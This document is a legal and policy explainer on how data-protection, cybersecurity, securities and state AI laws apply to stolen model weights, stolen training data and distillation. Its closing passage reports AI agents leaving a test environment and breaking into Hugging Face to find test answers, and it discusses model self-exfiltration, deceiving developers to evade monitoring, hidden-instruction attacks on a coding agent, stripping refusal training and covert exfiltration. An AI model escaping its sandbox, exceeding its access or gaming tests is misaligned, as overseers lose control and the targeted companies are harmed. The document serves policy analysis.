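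Stolen weights may count as personal data, because a model can sometimes reproduce details about people from its training data. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued earlier that year that language models do not store personal data at all. Under the Board's opinion, whether a model is anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from it. A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore have to assess that risk within three days, and would be safer if it had already tested for it.

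### Staged reports from cloud companies

The NIS2 directive sets security duties for important services in the EU, including cloud computing and data centers. It covers medium-sized and large cloud companies, and those based outside the EU must appoint a representative if they offer services there. An inference host such as Fireworks might count as a cloud company because it rents out shared computing power, although it could argue that it sells model outputs instead.

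Under NIS2, a company reports a significant incident in stages to a national authority or incident-response team. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, it must send an early warning stating whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it must add a first assessment of the severity and impact. A final report, including the likely cause, is due within a month of that second report. If the incident is still going on then, the company sends a progress report first. Because early reports can be incomplete, a company has less reason to wait until it knows everything.

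For cloud companies, a 2024 implementing regulation defines which incidents are significant, including any that has caused or could cause the theft of the company's own trade secrets. Unreleased weights should qualify as trade secrets if the company took reasonable steps to keep them secret. If the weights belong to a customer, a different provision would apply, which covers suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data stored or processed for the cloud service. Weights therefore fit NIS2 better than any of the American rules, even though the directive does not mention them.

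### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act covers models more directly. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The duty also applies to non-European developers that put their models on the EU market.

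The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention stolen weights, and a developer could argue that a thief who has copied a model but not yet used it has caused none of these harms.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter treats the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" as a serious cybersecurity breach and gives the developer five days to send a first report. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within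 60 days of resolving it.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers ordinary theft by people. The five days run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's "involvement" in the incident, an odd way to describe a file that someone copied. But the brackets around "self" suggest that the drafters meant to cover both a model that copies itself and a person who steals it.

A second difficulty is that the Act may not cover thefts of unreleased models, which may be the most valuable ones to steal. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a developer could claim that this exemption covers a theft during training. The Commission's 2025 guidelines support a broader reading of the Act, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run.

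Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rule on weights, and Meta refused to sign. Developers that have not signed must still follow Article 55, but they can propose another way to comply and might argue that they don't have to report a theft of weights.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI policy research organization GovAI, says OpenAI notified EU authorities about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face. GovAI criticizes the EU system for not requiring an independent investigation. Without one, the AI Office may have to rely heavily on the developer's own account.

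### One theft under seven regimes

Suppose intruders copy the weights of a listed developer's leading model from a cloud company's machines in Ireland, and both companies learn of it on Monday, March 1, 2027. The model is on sale in Europe, and the developer has signed the Code. The cloud company must send its early warning by March 2 and its fuller report by March 4. The developer's report to the AI Office is due by March 6. If the developer decides on March 8 that the theft is material, it must tell investors by March 12. The earlier reports would normally stay confidential, so the public might first learn of the theft from the investor filing.

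| Regime | Who must report | What triggers a report | First deadline | Would stolen weights alone qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Companies listed in the US; foreign issuers use Form 6-K | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material | Yes, if material to investors |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | Larger companies in critical sectors, and some smaller ones | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours after reasonable belief; not yet in force as of November 10, 2026 | Probably |
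| White House statement | All AI companies | An incident involving their models | "Immediately", with no stated penalty | Unclear |
| FTC's general powers | No general duty to report | The FTC can investigate unfair or deceptive conduct | None | No report due, but an investigation is possible |
| GDPR | Controllers of personal data | A breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware | Only if personal data can be extracted from the model |
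| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large cloud companies, among others | A significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware | Probably, for a cloud company |
| AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Five days for stolen weights under the Code | Yes under the Code; doubtful under the Act alone |

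## Stolen model weights and stolen training data

A person steals model weights by copying them without permission from the company that controls them. The thief may be a hacker, an employee of the company, or someone at a customer who passes on a copy that the customer had agreed to keep private. The two best-known cases, involving Meta and Mistral, probably began with people who had permission to hold the files, so a definition limited to hacking would miss both. Training data can be stolen in the same ways, but the legal consequences differ. Training data often contains the kinds of personal information listed in state breach laws, while those laws don't clearly cover anything in model weights.

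### Weight theft and similar events

People use "stealing a model" for several events that leave the developer in very different positions.

| Event | What the other party gets | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working copy of the model | No |
| Unauthorized use of a running model | Answers, for as long as the access lasts | Yes |
| Theft of code or design secrets | Knowledge that helps in building a similar model | No, but the thief still has to train one |
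| Download of open weights | A working copy, with permission | No, and it chose this |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the same abilities | It can block further queries |

The misuse of Anthropic's Mythos was unauthorized use of a running model.

Design secrets are in some ways harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few machines, but its methods also exist in documents, chat messages and employees' heads. RAND, a US research organization, has published a separate guide to protecting these secrets, which it calls algorithmic insights, and lists 44 ways to steal them. A thief who has only the methods must still pay for a training run, but can reuse them for every later model.

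Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A person who downloads them takes nothing the developer wanted to keep secret, even if that person later breaks the license. The best open models are only some months behind the best closed ones, so a thief gains little from stealing weights unless the model is well ahead of the free alternatives or its developer thought it too dangerous to release.

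### What a thief can do with the weights

A developer that offers its model over the internet can monitor prompts, refuse some of them and ban users. It has none of these controls over a stolen copy, because the thief needs no account and the developer's software for filtering prompts and answers is not part of the weights. The weights do include the model's own tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but researchers have repeatedly removed this tendency from open models with a small amount of extra training, and a thief could do the same.

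The weights would also help someone attack the original model. With a full copy, an attacker can calculate which odd strings of text make the model break its rules, then try those strings on the developer's service.

Selling the public access to a stolen model looks less promising. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that even a government could not match OpenAI's prices, because it would have fewer chips and could not spread its costs over as many customers. A possible exception is a model that nobody could otherwise buy.

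A thief would also need powerful hardware to run a stolen model privately. If the model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and each takes up two bytes, the whole file is two terabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of the fast memory that the model needs, so the thief would need two of these servers, or one if they rounded each parameter to fit in one byte. A government could manage this easily, and a criminal group could probably rent the servers.

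A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. It can cancel a stolen access key within minutes, but it cannot delete a file on the thief's computer, and even if the police seized one copy, others might remain. It also cannot fix flaws in the stolen copy. The commercial damage shrinks as newer models come out, but the danger to the public may not, because a model that can help someone write malicious software can still do so after its developer retires it.

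### How long copying takes

The time needed to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ network speed in bits per second

The factor of 8 converts bytes to bits. The leading developers do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so the trillion-parameter model in the table is only an illustration. The smaller model is the size of the largest model in Meta's 2023 leak.

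| Model | File size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 130 gigabytes | 2.9 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

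Even over a gigabit connection, which is ordinary in an office and slow for a data center, a thief who got in on a Friday evening could copy the whole model well before Monday morning.

A developer can slow this down by limiting how fast data may leave the machines that hold the weights. At 10 megabits per second, the two-terabyte file would take about 18 and a half days to send, which gives the security team much longer to notice. But a thief can compress the weights first, and much more heavily than a business would, because it doesn't matter to the thief if unpacking the file is slow. Compression by a factor of 16 would cut the transfer time to about 28 hours.

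A patient thief can also hide the copying in normal traffic. Suppose a chatbot service sends a billion answers a day, averaging two kilobytes each, for a total of two terabytes, the size of the whole model. Copying the model over 30 days would increase outgoing traffic by about 3%, which is probably less than the normal daily variation. An alarm on total traffic would miss the theft, but an alarm on the few machines that store the weights might catch it.

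### Known leaks and alleged thefts

Meta announced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and agreed to use them only for noncommercial work. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the whole set. The leaker probably did not have to break in, because many approved researchers already had the files. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but users were already passing the files directly to each other. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, as a free download in July.

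On January 28, 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only through its own service. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older Mistral model. The leaked version stored its weights as rounded numbers to save space. According to Mensch, it also carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a developer recognize its own model. Mistral left the files online, and Mensch suggested that the uploader might credit the company.

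The public found out about both leaks because the leakers published the weights. If the customer's employee had sold the Mistral model privately, the watermark would have been useless until someone found a copy. These two cases are weak evidence of how often spies or criminals take weights, since a spy has good reason to hide the copy.

No developer appears to have confirmed the theft of a complete, leading closed model since then. The intruders at Fireworks reached only unfinished weights belonging to a few of its customers.

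In the best-documented case of AI espionage, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, stole design secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centers. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, the Justice Department announced. Ding copied the secrets between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, did not learn of these uploads until around the end of 2023.

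### Attack routes and security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights and sorted them into nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials first. Other categories include physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and bribing or threatening employees. Most of these methods are as old as computer crime, and intruders have already used some of them to steal other things from AI companies.

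Nevo and colleagues also defined five security levels. A company is at a given level if it could probably stop attackers of the corresponding strength. The attackers' budgets are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers a company could probably stop | Attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
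| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable governments | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's report "Securing AI Model Weights" recommends, among other measures, keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and guarding against insiders. It projects that protection against the strongest attackers will take years of further investment.

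Developers have since used the same scale or something close to it. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended security between levels 2 and 4, depending on how capable the model was, according to ailabwatch, a blog that tracks the companies' safety plans. The blog criticized DeepMind for only recommending these levels and giving no details that would make the recommendations credible. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard designed to make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", though "most attackers" does not include the most capable governments.

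Outsiders' estimates are similar. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights hosted by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most of them were just finishing level 2 or getting solidly to level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. The speaker also said that no company states its level publicly. These are informed guesses that may be out of date, and outsiders can't check them. If they are about right, a leading developer could probably stop a criminal gang, but an intelligence service that badly wanted its weights would have a good chance of getting them.

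### What stolen training data contains

"Training data" can mean almost anything, so the consequences of a theft depend on what was in the files.

| Contents | Who loses | Who can expect to hear about it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal records | The people described | Those people, if state law lists the type of data |
| Licensed books, articles or images | The publisher or artist | The publisher or artist, if the license requires notice |
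| A customer's dataset | The customer | The customer, usually under its contract |
| Answers written by experts | The company that paid for them | That company, under its contract with the supplier |
| Trade secrets, such as test questions and grading rules | The company that owns them | The owner, under its contract with whoever held them |

The first row is the only one in which the victim's right to notice comes mainly from breach statutes. These statutes can also apply to a customer's stolen dataset, but only if it contains the kinds of personal information they list. The theft of datasets from Fireworks could therefore have required one customer to notify thousands of people while leaving another with no legal duty to notify anyone.

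Text that a developer collected from public websites is worth relatively little to a thief, who could collect most of it again. Answers written by paid experts are worth more. If a developer pays doctors and lawyers $100 an hour to write 20,000 answers, and each answer takes an hour, the set costs $2 million, and a rival with a stolen copy gets it for nothing. The rival can also see which skills the developer is trying to improve, months before the new model appears. Stealing test questions does damage too, because a model trained on them can score well without having become any better.

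If a publisher licenses its archive to a developer and a thief copies it from the developer's servers, the publisher may find pirated copies online without knowing where they came from. It could learn the source only from the developer, which would have to disclose it only if the license required it.

### The Mercor breach

Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade answers for AI developers, held several of these kinds of data. Its clients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and investors had valued it at $10 billion.

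Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* reports that researchers traced the attack on Mercor to an earlier compromise of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. That compromise exposed secret tokens that programmers used to build other software. An attacker then inserted malicious code into some versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to send requests to AI models. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*.

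The malicious code gave the intruder access to some of Mercor's systems from March 24 to March 30, 2026, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026). (The notice calls LiteLLM a code-scanning tool, which better describes Trivy.) Mercor wrote that it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", though the intruder had time to download data. Mercor had publicly confirmed the breach by April 2, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Mercor also emailed its experts in early April to say it was investigating a security incident.

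Mercor dated its letter to each expert June 25, 87 days after the intruder's access ended. The letter listed which of the expert's personal details the intruder had downloaded. Mercor said it had needed time to review the data accurately. It offered two years of free credit monitoring, twice the minimum in California, to anyone who enrolled by October 1.

Whether the letter was late depends on the state. In California, Mercor could argue that it was still determining the scope of the breach. New York no longer allows extra time for that, so any New Yorkers whose listed information was in the files should probably have received a full notice by about the end of April. The early email may not have counted as one, because New York allows notice by email only to people who have agreed to receive it that way. Mercor could also argue that the 30 days began only when it confirmed the download, but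 the letter does not give that date.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have four terabytes of Mercor's data. Its listing mentioned candidate profiles, employers' data, source code, access keys and video interviews between contractors and AI systems. Hackread noted that nobody had independently verified the claim and that it was unclear how the group got the data, if it had any. Mercor has confirmed a download of personal information, but that does not confirm the rest of the list.

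By late April, contractors had filed at least seven proposed class actions, according to the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes allegations that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Much of the complaint is about what Mercor did before the breach. The plaintiffs allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits.

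State law entitled experts whose Social Security numbers were in the files to a letter notifying them of the breach, but AI developers whose unreleased projects were in the files had a right to notice only if their contracts with Mercor provided one. The developers may still have had more to do in response than the experts, because the group that gained access to Mythos had used some of the stolen information.

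### Distillation

Through distillation, a company can train its model to imitate another company's without breaking into its systems. It sends the other model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to answer in the same way. In March 2023, Stanford researchers did this openly, collecting 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500. They used the examples to train the smallest LLaMA model, which then followed instructions much better than before. Developers also routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

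On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* gives the allegations against each company.

| Company | What the agencies alleged |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organized campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
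| Moonshot AI | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning and training data, and attempts to manipulate Claude Code with hidden instructions |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

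According to the agencies, the companies opened accounts under false pretenses and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic automatically moved to another. In some prompts, the companies asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to recover the hidden reasoning that developers do not sell.

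In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Caixin Global, 2026). One reason such activity is hard to detect may be that the accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that the leading companies detect and prevent misuse "with mixed success", because stricter checks also make their products harder to use.

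The agencies suggested that developers secretly give slightly worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

China rejected the accusations the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). A spokesman for its embassy called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them.

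Some of the strongest arguments for distillation came from American companies. On July 24, before the advisory, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face. The signatories described distillation as a common and essential technique and asked policymakers to address unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial measures. They had commercial reasons for this view, since Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models and Meta used distillation for a model it released in August. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which pushed hardest for the investigation, would also gain from restrictions on their rivals.

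It is also unclear how much the Chinese companies gained. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the methods were growing more sophisticated. Reuters also reports that distillation could weaken the effect of US limits on chip sales to China, because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of their American rivals' models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled models may not hold up over time. If he is right, a distilled model is much less valuable than stolen weights.

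Press reports disagree about whether any of this is illegal. CyberScoop wrote that the US government was accusing the companies of "illegally" distilling models, while Reuters wrote in its story's caption that distillation is not illegal. Both are defensible because the technique is lawful, but some of the methods the agencies described may not be. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a customer who does this probably breaks a contract. It is not a security breach under state law, because the customer receives answers that the service was built to give and nobody acquires any of the personal information the law lists. If the customer used a stolen account, the theft of the login could be a breach, but the distillation still would not be.

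### Lawsuits and prosecutions

A developer whose weights were stolen could sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It would have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the weights secret and that their secrecy gave them economic value. A court could order the thief to stop using the weights and award the developer its losses and the thief's profits. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court could also award additional damages of up to twice that amount. Prosecutors can seek up to 10 years in prison for stealing a trade secret, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government.

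These remedies work best against a thief whom the developer can identify and a court can reach. They work poorly once the weights are on the internet, because the people who download them may be anonymous and live anywhere. Meta would also have struggled to call LLaMA a secret after sending copies to many researchers, although it could have pointed to the conditions they accepted.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization, and lets a victim sue if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. It applies more clearly to outside hackers than to employees, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by misusing information they are allowed to obtain. An engineer with permission to open the weights might therefore not violate the Act by copying them for a rival, although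 trade secret law would still apply.

Distillation is a harder case under both laws. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product works by studying it, and a distiller could argue that it did this with answers it had paid for. The developer could reply that lying to get an account is an improper way to obtain a secret. It could also cite *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that copying a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website could amount to theft of a trade secret, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The developer's best claim would probably concern the hidden reasoning, because it never offered that to customers.

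After *Van Buren*, breaking a website's terms is probably not a computer crime in itself, but returning after a ban is riskier. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that Power Ventures broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop in a letter. A distiller that opens new accounts each time a developer closes the old ones is in a similar position. Even so, a Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

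Neither the trade secret law nor the computer crime law requires the victim to tell anyone, though some newer state AI safety laws do mention weights. Under the older laws, a developer that discovered a theft of its weights could sue, call the FBI, or fire the employee responsible and say nothing. The company may well prefer silence, because a lawsuit is a public record, even if the judge seals the technical details. Customers and investors would learn from the filing that the company had lost control of its most valuable asset.

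In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers while the FTC was investigating the company's security. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements to keep quiet. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. A developer that hid a theft of model weights from an agency investigating its security could expose its managers to similar charges, even if it had no duty to report the theft.

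## Safety-incident reports under state AI laws and the Hugging Face case

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the developers of the largest AI models to report certain dangerous events to the state. These laws concern the harm a model could do to the public, so the duty to report does not depend on whether personal data such as Social Security numbers or diagnoses was exposed. Under all three laws, a developer has to report stolen model weights only if someone dies or is physically injured as a result. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the California office that receives these reports concluded that the law did not require a report.

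### Three laws with the same core

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It took effect on January 1, 2026. New York enacted the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). In March 2026, the state replaced it with a version much closer to SB 53. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027.

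The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act has no general effective-date clause, but Wilson Sonsini and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) both say that most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to report incidents should begin in 2027 because the statute applies a later date, in 2028, only to safety frameworks and independent audits, although one sentence in the Davis Wright Tremaine article could be read as delaying incident reports too. Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face.

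All three laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Later training of the same model counts toward the total. A model below the threshold is not covered, however capable it is, and outsiders often cannot check whether a model exceeds it because many developers do not publish how much computing they used. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

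A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the civil penalties under these laws for failing to report apply only to large ones.

The state AI laws do not cover companies that only host models, label data or rent out computers. If an intruder copied a frontier model's weights from a cloud company, any duty to report would fall on the model's developer. The laws would not require the cloud company to tell the developer about the theft, so the developer would have to rely on its contract with the cloud company for notice.

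### What counts as a critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in the same way.

| Kind of incident | What must happen | Must the harm have already happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk becomes real | Yes, on a very large scale |
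| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | Yes |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

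Deception counts as a safety incident only if it occurs outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers often test whether a model will deceive them, and without this exception they might have to report every test in which it does.

California's legislature narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators tried to address opponents' concerns by dropping a requirement for independent audits, raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowing the incident categories toward events that cause actual harm. New York and Illinois then adopted the narrower categories.

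### Deadlines, contents and secrecy

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
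| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First summary of reports due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The 72-hour deadline can start before a developer is certain. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe one has, according to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026). Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident, so a developer could argue that finding a suspicious log entry is not enough to start it.

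The 24-hour rule applies only if an event already qualifies as a "critical safety incident" and poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Suppose a developer learns that a terrorist group has copied its weights and plans to use them next week. Because nobody has been hurt yet, the theft does not qualify, and the rule's literal wording does not cover it. A court might read the rule more broadly to avoid this result, and the developer would probably call the FBI anyway.

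The report can be very short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms in all three states must also cover whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, though Illinois omits this from its list of required disclosures. A developer that later learns more, such as that the damage was much worse than it reported, may amend its report but does not have to. New York's office can require more information by regulation, including information gathered after an incident.

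The reports are exempt from public records laws. State officials may share them with other parts of government, and each state must periodically publish, or send to its legislature, a summary that does not identify the companies. If a state received only one or two reports in a year, it might be hard to write a useful summary without revealing which developer was involved.

Members of the public can also report an incident. The California emergency office's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a confidential portal for developers and the public. If a model attacked a company, the company could use the portal without waiting for the developer. But none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the company about the attack.

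### Stolen weights when nobody gets hurt

The weights clause covers unauthorized access, modification and exfiltration, with the condition "that results in death or bodily injury". The grammar supports applying this condition to all three, because they share the same object, the weights, and the condition comes after it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis by Arnold and Llerena (2026), also lists this clause among the categories that require actual harm. A lawyer might still argue that the condition applies only to exfiltration, so that access alone would be enough.

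Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's best unreleased model in January 2027. The developer finds out in March, and as far as anyone knows, the service has not used the model to hurt anybody. The weights and loss-of-control clauses do not apply because there has been no death or injury. The deception clause does not apply because human spies took the weights and the model did not deceive anyone.

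Catastrophic harm requires a frontier model to do one of the listed things, such as carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. Here people copied the file, so the developer's loss would not qualify, even though the laws count intangible property and the model could be worth more than $1 billion. The result could be different if another company's model broke in and copied the weights on its own. Even then, a loss of more than $1 billion would be hard to prove, because the developer would still have its own copy. New York and Illinois also exclude any fall in the value of a company's shares.

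The developer would therefore owe no incident report in any of the three states. If the intelligence service used the model in November to attack a hospital and a patient died, the theft would become reportable. But the stolen copy would run on machines the developer could not monitor, and the attackers would have no reason to say which model they had used, so the developer might never connect the death with the theft.

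New York's original RAISE Act was broader. Its definition of a "safety incident", published by the New York State Senate, included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the other kinds were a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorized use of a model. An incident did not have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

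The developer in the example would probably have had to report the theft under that version. It could have argued that the spies might only study the model, and that the theft alone did not show an increased risk of mass harm. The strongest evidence against the developer might have come from its own safety tests. If those tests had found that the model, without its safeguards, could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer would have struggled to claim that a stolen copy without those safeguards added no risk. A developer would probably not have had to report the theft of an old model that was no better than those anyone can download.

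The group that used Anthropic's Mythos without permission is a harder case under the original act, which listed unauthorized use. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, which is some evidence of risk. But the group reportedly used it for harmless tasks, and Anthropic could cut off the access. Under the present laws, Anthropic would have nothing to report without an injury or deception by the model.

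New York's change simplifies matters for developers by letting them use one definition in all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the shared template a de facto national standard. But a theft that falls outside the definition in one state also falls outside it in the other two.

Other parts of the laws might still reveal a theft. A large developer must publish a framework describing its safety practices, including how it protects unreleased weights, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not follow it. If spies got in because the developer had ignored its framework, the developer would have violated the law even though the theft itself was not reportable. From 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit of compliance, and the auditor might learn of a theft. The developer must publish the audit report but may remove details to protect its cybersecurity.

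An employee could also report the problem. Illinois protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A security engineer who knew that a foreign government had a dangerous model might meet this test. California has similar protections, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's act has none. Even where protections exist, the state would be relying on an employee to risk their career by reporting a theft that it could have required the company to report.

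### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that left OpenAI's test environment and broke into Hugging Face were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Arnold and Llerena, they were looking for the answers to OpenAI's test of their hacking skills, and nobody appears to have told them to attack another company.

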